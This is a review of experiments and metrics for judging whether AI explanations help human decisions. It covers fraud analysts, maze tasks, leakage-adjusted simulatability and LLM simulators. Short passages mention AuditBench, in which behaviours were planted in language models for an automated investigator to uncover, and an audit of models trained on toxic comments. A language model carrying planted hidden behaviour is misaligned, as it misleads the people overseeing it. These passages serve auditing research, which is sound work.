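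The main weakness is that three people made all the decisions, although they were the retailer's entire team of fraud analysts. They also went through the conditions in a fixed order, beginning with the data alone and ending with the meaningless explanations. Practice may therefore partly explain why they worked faster with the score, and may also explain why the meaningless explanations slowed them no more than SHAP did. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts got better at ignoring explanations as they went along.

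Neither fraud study tested whether analysts could predict the model. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, LIME was the only method that significantly improved students' predictions on tabular data. It brought no measurable benefit to the fraud analysts, who also worked with tabular data. The models and the people were different, so the contrast is suggestive at most. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that being able to predict a model is unlikely to be necessary or sufficient for making good decisions with it.

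### A cheaper stand-in for assigning reviewers

Chen and Talwalkar, who took part in the second fraud study at Carnegie Mellon University, write in a blog post that it was hard to run because the analysts had to take time away from their regular work. For their next project, on matching scientific papers to suitable reviewers, they and their colleagues started with a simpler task and ordinary participants.

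At a conference, software ranks possible reviewers by how similar their past publications are to the submitted paper, and a senior academic chooses among them. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the paper with a short news summary and the reviewers with three news articles. The 271 participants had up to three minutes to pick the article the summary described. They saw a similarity score for each article, and most also saw highlighted text.

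Although this is a proxy task, participants made their own decisions, so it is closer to real use than guessing the AI's answer.

On the hard questions, all three articles covered similar events, and the highest-scoring one was correct only a third of the time. People who saw only the scores chose correctly 46.6% of the time. Those who also saw SHAP highlights, which marked the words behind the similarity score, chose correctly 35.2% of the time, barely more than if they had guessed or always picked the highest score.

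Kim and colleagues also designed highlights for this task. For each sentence of the summary, a program marked the most similar sentences in each article and any phrases that matched exactly. The better of two versions raised accuracy to 58.6% and cut the average time from 41.7 to 32.9 seconds. In every group that saw highlights, including the SHAP group, most participants said the highlights were helpful.

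One example shows why the results differed so much. A summary about a volcano in Chile mentioned rising river levels, a detail that only the correct article contained. The task-specific highlights marked this detail, but SHAP did not visibly highlight it. SHAP explains the model's score, and an accurate explanation of a misleading score doesn't help anyone find the right article. The task-specific highlights helped people decide, even though they would be useless for explaining the model.

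Nobody has yet shown that the result holds for academics assigning reviewers. Chen and Talwalkar present proxy tasks as a way to narrow down the candidates before a more expensive study, and say that even with proxy tasks, researchers need to think carefully about whether the results will carry over.

### When an explanation makes the answer easy to check

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are the best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI recommended the correct exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

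In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. With recommendations alone, over-reliance was higher on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. Explanations clearly reduced over-reliance only on the largest mazes, where they also raised accuracy.

Other experiments in the series varied the explanation and the pay. Over-reliance fell further when participants could easily check the path than when they had to follow written directions such as "left, up, right". It also fell when a correct answer earned more money. These results are evidence against the view that people follow bad advice simply because they can't help trusting an explanation.

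A forward simulation test that displayed the explanation would not detect any of this. The path ends at the exit the AI recommends, so anyone who looks at it can predict the AI's answer, whatever the size of the maze. The explanation was useful because it let people quickly discover that the answer was wrong.

Mazes are unusual because anyone can see when a path crosses a wall, and the researchers made sure that every mistake had this visible flaw. The list of factors behind a wrong loan decision has no such flaw. The applicant may really have a high debt ratio, and that ratio may have driven the classifier's output, yet it may not be a good enough reason to refuse the loan.

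### Experts who could inspect the evidence

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) obtained a more favourable result with professionals in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Eight sleep specialists marked arousals, brief disturbances of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity and other signals. Each worked through about 12 hours of recordings, without help, with a black-box AI and with a transparent version of the same AI. They had the AI's help either from the start or only afterwards, as a quality check on their own markings.

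When the specialists used the AI for this final check, their median performance at identifying individual arousals was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the black box. Transparency and the final check both took extra time. Seven of the eight specialists said they would adopt the system with minor or no changes.

Several features of the task made checking easier than in the fraud studies. The AI pointed to a particular moment in the recording, and its local explanation marked which signals mattered in the surrounding minute. A specialist could look at those signals and judge whether an arousal had occurred. The researchers had also set the AI to avoid missing arousals even if that meant more false alarms, so specialists had candidates to reject.

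The 30% gain can't be credited to explanations alone, though, because the transparent version displayed the AI's confidence and decision threshold as well as the influential signals. In the review experiments, confidence alone provided all the measurable benefit, so a version with confidence but no attributions would have been a useful comparison. The experiment also had only eight participants. Kraft and colleagues found that people with AI help outperformed unaided experts, but they scored both groups against the clinical standard used to train the AI, which favors answers closer to the AI's.

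Most of the specialists preferred to have the AI's help from the start, which was also faster, but using it as a final check gave more accurate counts of arousals. Like the third apartment experiment, where people formed their own view before they saw the model, the final check makes people look at the case before the AI can direct their attention elsewhere.

None of these studies tested whether expertise affects who benefits from explanations, which would require experts and laypeople to do the same task with the same explanations. The fraud analysts were experts, yet explanations didn't help them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that their model relied on signals the analysts already knew, in which case an explanation told them little that was new.

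### Long conversations with an explainer

If people ignore explanations because they find them tedious, a more engaging format might help. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this idea on loan applications in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* The 306 participants judged whether each of ten applicants was creditworthy, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer.

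A control group saw only the recommendation. The second group could browse five kinds of explanation on a dashboard. Two more groups got the same explanations by choosing questions in a scripted chat, and one of these chats also mentioned the features the participant had considered important. The last group, which was not in the registered plan, could type questions to an assistant based on GPT-4.

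| | Control | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Chat using the person's own reasons | GPT-4 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
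| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more, but accuracy didn't change significantly (p = .059), and no group reached the AI's 70% accuracy. People accepted more good advice but gave up more of their own correct answers. The group with the GPT-4 assistant spent the most time and was the least likely to defend a correct answer. Each participant faced only three wrong recommendations, so the percentages for those cases are based on few decisions per person. Even so, the control group differed significantly from every other group on this measure.

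As a rough test of understanding, He and colleagues also asked people to name the three features that mattered most to their decisions, and compared these with SHAP's ranking of the features that most influenced the AI. The group with the GPT-4 assistant matched the ranking significantly worse than the other groups with explanations, and was also the worst at resisting bad advice. He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation gave people a better understanding than the dashboard did, but their planned test found no significant difference between the dashboard and the scripted chats.

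They suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. The experiment doesn't establish that cause, but it does show that people can spend time with explanations without examining them critically. Explanations of a wrong recommendation mostly give reasons to accept it, so a longer conversation may give people more of those reasons.

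### When the ability to predict a model is useful

In all these decision tasks, people can see the AI's recommendation. A loan officer who sees that the classifier recommends rejection gains nothing directly from being able to predict it. That ability helps only if it lets the officer recognise a bad rejection, which also requires knowing something about lending that the classifier does not capture.

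Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their model's coefficients to construct a case that it would get badly wrong. They saw that the model added $350,000 for every extra bathroom, and they knew that three bathrooms make little sense in a one-bedroom apartment. Participants who saw the coefficients had the same information, but they were pricing one apartment after another, while the researchers were looking for failures. Warning participants about unusual apartments removed the harm from seeing the coefficients, but people who saw them still did no better than people with the black box.

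Prediction tests are closer to real use when the model's output isn't available when people have to decide. An auditor may need to anticipate how a classifier will treat applicants it hasn't yet seen, and a field worker may have to apply a scoring rule from memory. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite the field worker's situation as a reason to want a model that is easy to simulate, and their transparent two-feature model was clearly the best of the four for that purpose.

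## Scoring an explanation by the decision it improves

Many of the decision experiments found that explanations made little difference, which is hard to interpret. The explanation may have been useless, people may have used it badly, or no explanation could have helped with the task. Hullman (2024) complained in the blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* that many experiments that rank explanation methods are uninformative because they define the decision too loosely. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) propose in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers first state the decision, then calculate how much an explanation could improve it, and only then test the explanation on people.

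### Three values of an explanation

To define a decision in this sense, a researcher lists what the person can do (the actions a), what the person doesn't know (the states s) and how good each action is in each state (the utility u(a, s)). For a loan officer, the actions are to approve or refuse, the state is whether the applicant would repay, and the utility is the bank's profit or loss. The researcher also needs data on how often each state occurs and what information comes with it.

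Whether an explanation has any value can depend on the choice of utility. In one of Hullman and colleagues' examples, a doctor is deciding whether to do a biopsy, which scores 0 if the patient has the disease and −100 if not. Doing nothing scores −10. If q is the probability of disease, the biopsy is better when −100(1 − q) > −10, which means when q is above 90%. An explanation that moves the doctor's estimate from 20% to 85% has no value here, because the doctor does no biopsy either way.

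To find out how much information could help, Hullman and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows every statistical relationship in the data and always picks the best action. With information V, this decision-maker's average score is

R_V = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

With no information about the individual case, the best policy is to take the same action every time, which scores R_∅ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]. The three values are then

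- theoretic value = R_X − R_∅
- potential complementary value = R_{H,X} − R_H
- behavioural value = B − B₀

Here X stands for the features of the case, and H for the judgement people make on their own. B is the average score of real people who see the explanation, and B₀ is the average score of people who see everything except the explanation. The theoretic value is the most that information about individual cases could add. The complementary value is the part that people's own judgements don't already contain. The behavioural value is the causal effect of showing the explanation, and it is negative if the explanation makes decisions worse.

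The first two formulas do not include the explanation. A LIME list or a heatmap is calculated from the input and the output, so an ideal decision-maker who has both could work out anything it contains. Hullman and colleagues prove that such an explanation adds nothing to this decision-maker's score. It can still help people, who may misjudge what the features imply or fail to act consistently on what they know. But it helps them only by making information already in the features easier to use, so its value cannot exceed that of the features.

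Swapping LIME for SHAP therefore doesn't change the ceiling. Researchers can use the theoretic value to identify tasks that are unsuitable for testing explanations, but not to determine which explanation is better.

### A flag worth up to 7.5 points

People often see only the AI's answer and the explanation, because they don't have the features or the time to read them. The explanation can then give even an ideal decision-maker new information. Its maximum value is the ideal decision-maker's score with the answer and the explanation, minus their score with the answer alone.

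Suppose a classifier makes 200 yes-or-no decisions and gets 75% of them right. Its explanation flags 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| No flag | 135 | 20 | 155 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Without the flag, the best policy is to accept every answer, which gives 75% accuracy. With the flag, the best policy is to override the 45 flagged answers, two thirds of which are wrong, and accept the rest. That gives 30 correct overrides and 135 correct acceptances, or 165 correct decisions out of 200 (82.5%), so the explanation can raise accuracy by up to 7.5 percentage points.

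In general, if the AI is right with probability p and the flag marks a share h of its errors and a share f of its correct answers, the flag is worth

max(0, (1 − p) · h − p · f)

The same flag would be worth nothing with an AI that is right 90% of the time, because overriding the AI whenever the flag appears would correct 6% of all decisions and spoil 9%. The break-even point is an AI that is right about 86% of the time. Even with an AI that is right 75% of the time, the flag is worthless if a needless override does more than twice as much harm as an accepted error.

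Participants in a forward simulation test could use the explanation "refused because the score fell below the cut-off" to predict the classifier's output every time, but it is useless to a loan officer who can already see the refusal.

The flag could do badly on the same test. If it is equally common among approvals and refusals, it doesn't help participants predict the output unless they know the right answers. Participants who do know them could predict the opposite of the right answer whenever they see a flag, which would raise their score from 75% to 82.5%. So whether a simulation test detects the flag's value depends on whether participants know the right answers, which is a detail of the test's design and has nothing to do with the explanation.

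The flag's complementary value depends on what people already notice. Suppose loan officers without the flag override 20 of the 50 errors and 10 of the 150 correct answers, which makes them 80% accurate. If the flag covers all 30 overridden cases, an ideal decision-maker who combined it with the officers' judgements would reach 82.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. If the flag covers none of them, the same decision-maker would reach 87.5%, a gain of 7.5 points. Officers who were 81% accurate with the flag would have achieved 40% of the available improvement in the first case and 13% in the second.

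### Checking the ceiling before the experiment

Hullman and colleagues recommend calculating the theoretic value first and looking for another task if that value is small. The researcher then collects people's unaided judgements and calculates the complementary value. If that is also large enough, the researcher runs a controlled experiment and compares the behavioural value with both ceilings. People who score far below the ideal decision-maker may need a better explanation or more training.

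One example is estimating house prices from the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material. These features reduced an ideal decision-maker's error by 24.2 percentage points when it otherwise knew only the general distribution of prices, but by 9 points when it also had people's own estimates, which already contained much of the same information. A researcher who knew only the first figure would expect far too much from an explanation.

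The calculation is harder for images and text. Every chest X-ray is different, so a naive calculation would let the ideal decision-maker memorise the right answer for each one and score perfectly. Hullman and colleagues group similar cases into clusters and check that the resulting score holds up on data they set aside. But the ceiling then applies only to someone who sees just the clusters, and people who see the original X-rays have more information and could in principle exceed it. Hullman and colleagues therefore say a user study should show people the clustered information. Radiologists don't work that way, so for images the ceiling is better treated as an estimate.

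Hullman and colleagues applied the method to heart problems visible on chest X-rays, using blood tests to establish which patients were ill and radiology reports to infer what doctors would have decided. They also reanalysed existing data on fake hotel reviews and on the reviews that Bansal and colleagues had used. Such reanalysis needs no new participants, but its weakness is that some inputs are reconstructed. The hotel data, for example, did not include the explanations that participants had seen, so the team generated them again from the original instructions.

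*Explanations are a Means to an End* appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. By then, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's internal calculations, were also debating what their findings were for. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging such work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action helps. Hullman replies in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that "concrete task" stays vague until someone writes down the states, actions, information and scoring.

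Hullman and colleagues give the example of an audit of two language models, one trained on toxic internet comments and the other on non-toxic ones. The auditor sees a prompt and one model's response, and has to say whether that model was trained on toxic comments. In some conditions, the auditor also sees descriptions of up to five patterns in the model's internal activity. These patterns come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break that activity into separate patterns.

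The auditor in this example was a language model, Qwen3-14B, so the results are not evidence about human auditors. The same model had also written the descriptions. Its instructions as auditor left out how common toxic training was and how its answers would be scored. Hullman argues in a blog post that human participants must know both, because otherwise researchers may score them on a different decision from the one they thought they were making.

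In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a gap like the one between theoretic and behavioural value. They planted behaviours in language models and gave an automated investigator various tools for finding them. Some tools produced relevant evidence when tested alone but did not make the investigator more successful. The investigator used these tools too little, failed to separate evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into the right hypothesis.

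### Which qualities matter for which use

A researcher who can't run a decision experiment may want to know which properties of an explanation to check. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts and 32 crowdworkers with investment experience to rate the importance of 12 criteria in different situations. The experts considered one of five applications, such as loans or medical diagnosis, and the crowdworkers considered an AI that helps with personal investments. The table gives some of the combined averages on a five-point scale.

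| | Assessing what an AI can do | Supporting a decision | Learning about a subject | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Communicating the AI's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.06 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.03 | 4.28 |
| Consistency across similar cases | 4.06 | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |

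Faithfulness was the clear priority for auditing, while communicating uncertainty came first for decision support. Completeness differed most between the two uses, by almost a full point. A loan officer judging one applicant doesn't need an account of the whole classifier, but a lawyer looking for discrimination needs to know that the explanation leaves nothing out.

Liao and colleagues point out that a simulatability test does not measure whether an explanation communicates uncertainty. They suggest asking people directly whether a prediction is uncertain. The flag in the worked example would do well on that test, but the "below the cut-off" explanation would fail.

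These ratings are opinions about imagined situations. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may not match how much each quality affects what people do, and the food experiment is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Liao and colleagues also suggest combining a method's scores on all the criteria, weighted by importance for the intended use. That seems risky for audits, because a high score for ease of understanding could make up for low faithfulness.

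### Unclear goals, high costs and null results

A researcher has to choose the decision before calculating any of these values, but some research has no decision to inform yet. Orgad and colleagues defend exploratory work on these grounds. They cite a 2021 study that described certain layers of a language model as key-value memory. The study recommended no action, but other researchers later used the idea to edit what models had learned. The framework is a fair test of methods that developers advertise as aids to doctors or loan officers, but a poor one for exploratory studies when they first appear.

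Even with a known decision, the utility may leave out something important. A reader of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined a loan officer who learns that the AI rejected an applicant because the applicant is trans and therefore has less job security. The officer might grant the loan, which would count as a worse decision if repayment is the only measure. The explanation would then have a negative value because it let the officer act on a principle that the bank's formula ignores. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover decisions that researchers have specified wrongly. When only the relative costs of errors are in doubt, Hullman and colleagues can calculate the lowest theoretic value across a whole family of utilities, but this doesn't account for a principle that nobody thought to include.

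Many explanations also serve several purposes. For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Understanding patterns in data and increasing trust were each a goal for 59%, and debugging for 53%, so many projects had more than one goal. A researcher can calculate a separate value for each purpose, but the values may conflict. The flag helps a loan officer, but the rejected applicant can't learn from it what to change. To combine the values into one score, someone has to decide how much weight to give the applicant's interests relative to the bank's.

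Experiments on real decisions also take a lot of expert time. In the first fraud study, Jesus and colleagues kept the samples small partly because the analysts had little time. They sized the sample for each explanation method to detect a difference of 15 points, twice the largest benefit the flag could have. The second study needed 3,500 decisions from the same three analysts, or about 60 hours of work at the average times reported. That total includes time that Amarasinghe and colleagues added for cases passed to a senior colleague.

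Detecting smaller effects requires much larger studies. By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 460 independent decisions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 82.5%, and about 3,800 for a rise from 80% to 82.5%. This is the best practical reason to calculate the ceilings first, since they can show that an affordable experiment has little chance of finding anything.

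Expensive studies don't guarantee a clear answer either. The two fraud studies had different results even on whether the model's risk score made the analysts more accurate, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect this was because the studies were designed differently. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in only 11%. They suspect that the expense and time involved put researchers off.

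When an experiment finds no effect, the way the explanation was presented may be the reason. The fraud analysts said in interviews that they wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions. They also wanted the explanations to rearrange the screen so that they wouldn't have to scan the whole transaction. Nobody tested those changes, so the null result is evidence against the explanations as displayed and weaker evidence against their content.

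In a blog post, Hullman suggests narrowing down the cause by asking people for a probability as well as a decision. If officers still think the classifier is probably right when the flag appears, they haven't understood what the flag means. If they think it is probably wrong but accept its answer anyway, the problem is in how they act on the information, and a clearer flag is unlikely to help.

### When predicting the model is the decision

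Simulation tests are a special case of this framework. If the unknown state is the model's output on an input nobody has run yet, the action is a prediction of that output, and a correct prediction scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, then the average score is simulation accuracy.

Hullman and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant rejected by an online lender. To find a change that would get the loan approved, the applicant has to predict what the lender's model will do with an altered application. Counterfactual simulation is close to this task, and would be closer if participants chose the changes themselves and were limited to changes an applicant could make.

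Auditors are in a similar position when they have to anticipate failures, but accuracy alone can be a poor measure of how well they do it. Suppose that changing only the postcode reverses a classifier's decision for 20 of 1,000 applicants. An auditor who predicts that it never does will be right 98% of the time but miss every sign of discrimination. On a balanced test like Hase and Bansal's, where half of the changes reverse the decision, the same auditor would score 50%.

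The lawyer doesn't need to predict anything if they can run the classifier on all 1,000 pairs. If access is limited, a researcher could give auditors a fixed number of runs and count how many failures they find with and without the explanation.

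## Replacing people with model simulators

Simulation tests with people are usually too small to rank explanation methods. Hase and Bansal's test with students, for example, left most of its comparisons inconclusive. If another AI model takes the participant's place, researchers can collect far more predictions and repeat the test whenever they adjust a method. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) point out in *ALMANACS* that developers who depend on human participants can't tune a method's settings automatically.

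Models and people don't learn from explanations in the same way. A model could use an explanation that no person could read, such as a list of all the task model's weights. A language model may also already be able to do the task model's job, so it can score well without any explanation.

### Explanations that contain the answer

Free-text explanations often leak the output they explain, for example by ending with "so the application should be refused". Hase and Bansal kept explanations out of the test items for this reason. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, published the same year, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed the simulator an explanation of the output it had to predict and corrected for leakage afterwards.

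Their task models answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, or judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models also wrote explanations. The simulator was T5, a small language model that the researchers trained to predict the task model's outputs. During training they randomly removed either the input or the explanation, so they could later test the simulator on each one alone.

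They calculate leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) in three steps:

1. If the simulator predicts an output correctly from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking.
2. Within the leaking group and the non-leaking group, they subtract the simulator's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with both the input and the explanation.
3. They average the two differences, giving both groups equal weight whatever their size.

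In symbols,

LAS = ½ (G₀ + G₁), with Gₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ [ c(xᵢ, eᵢ) − c(xᵢ) ]

where the sum runs over the nₖ items in group k (0 for non-leaking, 1 for leaking), xᵢ is the input, eᵢ is the explanation, and c is 1 if the simulator's prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a simulator predicts a loan classifier's output for 1,000 applications, and 900 of the explanations leak.

| | Leaking | Non-leaking | All |
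|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct from the application alone | 630 (70%) | 70 (70%) | 700 (70%) |
| Correct with the explanation too | 900 (100%) | 42 (42%) | 942 (94.2%) |
| Gain in percentage points | +30 | −28 | +24.2 |

Explanations that gave the answer away raised the simulator's score by 30 points, while the others misled it and lowered its score by 28. The adjusted gain is the average of these two effects, (30 − 28) / 2 = 1 point, compared with a raw gain of 24.2 points.

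One of the real systems, which wrote its explanations without taking its own answer into account, had this problem. On the sentence pairs, the simulator predicted 93.7% of the system's outputs correctly when given the explanations, but the system's LAS was −15.8, mainly because the non-leaking explanations were misleading. Another system wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one. Its explanations had a simulator accuracy of 99.8% and a LAS of 6.7, compared with 98.4% and 4.3 for explanations written by people.

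The adjustment reduces the effect of leakage but doesn't remove it. If the 100 non-leaking explanations in the loan example had made no difference, LAS would have been 15, even if the other 900 had only restated the answer. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) make a similar objection in *Evaluating Explanations*.

The equal weighting can also make a score depend on very few items. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations for the sentence pairs leaked, so the remaining 3% counted for half of the human score of 4.3. They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since people's explanations usually leak too. The human score also depended on the simulator, falling to −1.1 when the researchers replaced T5 with another language model, RoBERTa.

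Three of the researchers checked the T5 simulator by making the predictions for 600 items themselves. On 78% of the items, they agreed with T5 about whether the explanation leaked, but they agreed less about whether it helped. The explanation corrected T5's prediction in 159 cases but corrected the researchers' prediction in only 50 of those, often because they could already predict the output from the input alone.

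Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate the explanations, but LAS did not correlate well with the ratings. The best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could guess the answer from the explanation alone, which is another reason to doubt that ratings measure faithfulness.

### Teaching a student model

Pruthi and colleagues prevent this kind of leakage by removing explanations from the test. They compare the problem to university admissions. Someone who wants to know what an admissions committee looks for can study past applications and their outcomes. If the committee also explained those decisions, good explanations should make it easier to predict future decisions that come without them.

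The task model is the *teacher* and the simulator is the *student*. The researchers train one student on the teacher's outputs and another on the outputs and explanations. They then test both on new inputs without explanations:

value of the explanations = A(student trained with them) − A(student trained without them)

where A is the share of new inputs on which the student gives the same output as the teacher.

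Their main teacher classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation highlighted the 10% of words that an attribution method ranked highest. In one version, the student learned to put more weight on the highlighted words. In another, it learned to predict both the teacher's output and which words the explanation would highlight.

To check that leaking the teacher's answer no longer raised scores, they included a trivial explanation that highlighted the first tenth of a review if the output was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. A student that saw these highlights at test time could score 100%. Without seeing them at test time, a student trained on 1,000 reviews with the trivial explanations matched the teacher on 82.8% of new reviews, compared with 91.5% for a student trained without explanations. Training with highlights on the words the teacher gave the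 most weight (its attention) raised the figure to 93.9%. Training with LIME's highlights gave 91.3%, almost the same as training without explanations.

Attention ranked at or near the top for several kinds of student, including one with no attention mechanism. But the rankings of the methods varied with the student and the training procedure, with an average correlation of 0.52 (1 would mean identical rankings). The test reviews were also unbalanced, since the teacher was right about 93.5% of them.

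Pruthi and colleagues then tried a balanced version with 30 crowdworkers, who studied 40 reviews with explanations and predicted the teacher's output on 20 more without them. Accuracy was 69% for people who had seen attention highlights, 68% for LIME and 75% for random highlights. None of the differences was significant. The groups had only about ten people each, so the experiment can't rule out that attention helps, but it provides no evidence that the model students' ranking applies to people.

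### Half a million predictions for seven dollars

Researchers no longer need to train a simulator, because a general-purpose language model can read the examples and explanations in its prompt. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini this way to compare concept-based explanations.

In one of their tasks, the task model read a short biography and chose the person's occupation. The explanations described concepts in the model's internal activity by listing the words that activated them most, such as "dentist", "dental" and "teeth". They also showed which concepts counted towards each occupation.

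The full version of the prompt described the task and the concepts, then gave 20 biographies with the task model's outputs. GPT-4o-mini had to predict the output for 20 more biographies, without explanations of those outputs. The task model's outputs were correct for half of the 40 biographies, as in the tests with students.

The researchers ran 24,560 versions of the experiment with different datasets, task models, explanation methods and prompts. This produced almost half a million predictions, over 200 times as many as the students made, for about $7. The best way of finding concepts was non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the model's internal activity into parts that add together without cancelling out. Two other common methods did worse than no explanation at all. The rankings were almost identical for two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, though Poché and colleagues acknowledge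 there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

When the prompt used the real names of the occupations, explanations made no clear difference to the predictions. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the biographies itself and ignoring the concepts. They therefore added versions that replaced the names with labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon", and in these versions explanations clearly helped.

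### Solving the task instead of simulating the model

Poché and a largely new team repeated the experiment in September 2026, in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used different task models and four newer simulators, and added feature attributions and free-text rationales. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before. The team also investigated how the simulators made their predictions.

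In one condition, the simulator saw only a task description, the class names and the inputs, with no explanations or examples of the task model's behaviour. It still matched the task model on more than 70% of the items in several datasets.

A simulator that classified every item correctly would have scored only 50%, because the task model got half of the items wrong. To reach 70%, the simulator had to make the same mistake as the task model on at least 40% of those items. That is plausible when classes are easy to confuse. For example, a surgeon's biography may read like a physician's, and two models that classify it independently may both answer "physician".

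The IMDB film reviews were easier, and the simulators answered over 90% of them correctly even without examples. As a result, they matched the task model only about half the time. Examples and explanations barely changed this, even though the examples showed the task model making mistakes.

Under the team's interpretation, the *shortcut hypothesis*, a simulator's predictions depend mainly on its own ability to do the task, and explanations change them only slightly. For three of the four simulators, concept explanations typically added one to three percentage points, and free-text rationales brought no reliable gain. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, generally did worse with explanations.

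Small gains could also mean that the explanations contained little information, but one comparison makes this less likely to be the only reason. For the class "dentist", one concept method listed "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence in favour, while another listed only academic words, such as "Professor" and "Faculty", as evidence against. Both methods averaged 71.2% on the group of occupations that included dentists.

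When the team told a simulator to reproduce another classifier's output even if it disagreed, its scores generally fell. Explanations helped most on a dataset with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did less well without explanations. These results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations, and the team doesn't claim to have proved it.

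### An explanation that only names the class

Replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0" stops a simulator from using its prior knowledge of surgeons to answer, but creates another shortcut. The simulator can still recognise a surgeon's biography, so it only has to infer which label means "surgeon".

The replication team demonstrated this with a baseline called *classes-as-concepts*, in which each concept is the name of a class. It explains the output "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon", which reveals nothing about how the task model tells surgeons from physicians. When the class names were visible, this baseline's score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.2 percentage points. When the names were hidden, it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation.

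This baseline works even though the test items have no explanations. Once an explanation links Class_0 to "surgeon", the simulator can use that link on every new biography, so the safeguard used by Pruthi and colleagues doesn't prevent this kind of leakage.

Real explanations can also reveal which class each label stands for. A concept described by "dentistry", "dentist" and "teeth" makes it obvious which label stands for dentists. Some of the gain in the original experiment may therefore have come from identifying the labels, and methods may have ranked highly because their concepts resembled class names. Replacing the class names in the explanations too wouldn't be enough, because "teeth" would still identify the label.

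### Safeguards

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* ends with five recommendations for researchers who use model simulators:

- Include extra items that the task model gets wrong.
- Compare every method with a baseline that only leaks the labels, such as classes-as-concepts.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test on enough random samples, and report the size of the effects as well as their significance.
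- Choose new or difficult tasks that simulators can't solve with what they learned in training.

The original experiment already followed the first recommendation. Balancing the items didn't stop simulators from solving the task themselves, but it made this visible on the IMDB reviews. The last recommendation addresses the cause, but it will need regular updating because a task that is difficult for one generation of models may be easy for the next. The replication used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. More capable simulators might make better use of explanations, but they could also solve more tasks without them.

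Another check is to give the simulator an explanation from a model other than the one it is predicting. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. Reading Llama-3's step-by-step reasoning about one question raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at predicting Llama-3's answer to another by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy at predicting the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which helps in predicting any model that reads it.

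### Questions with no right answer

The 2023 ALMANACS benchmark made this shortcut harder to take by using questions without an objectively correct answer. Mills and colleagues wrote yes-or-no scenarios on twelve topics related to AI safety, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power-seeking. They varied the details of each scenario and reserved some details for the test, so the simulator had to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

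The task models were two small open models. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the task model's probability of answering "yes" and, in most conditions, an explanation of each answer. It then predicted the probability for a new question without an explanation. If the true probability is y and the prediction is ŷ, the error is

y · log(y / ŷ) + (1 − y) · log((1 − y) / (1 − ŷ))

which is 0 for a perfect prediction and, with natural logarithms, about 0.09 for a prediction of 60% when the truth is 80%.

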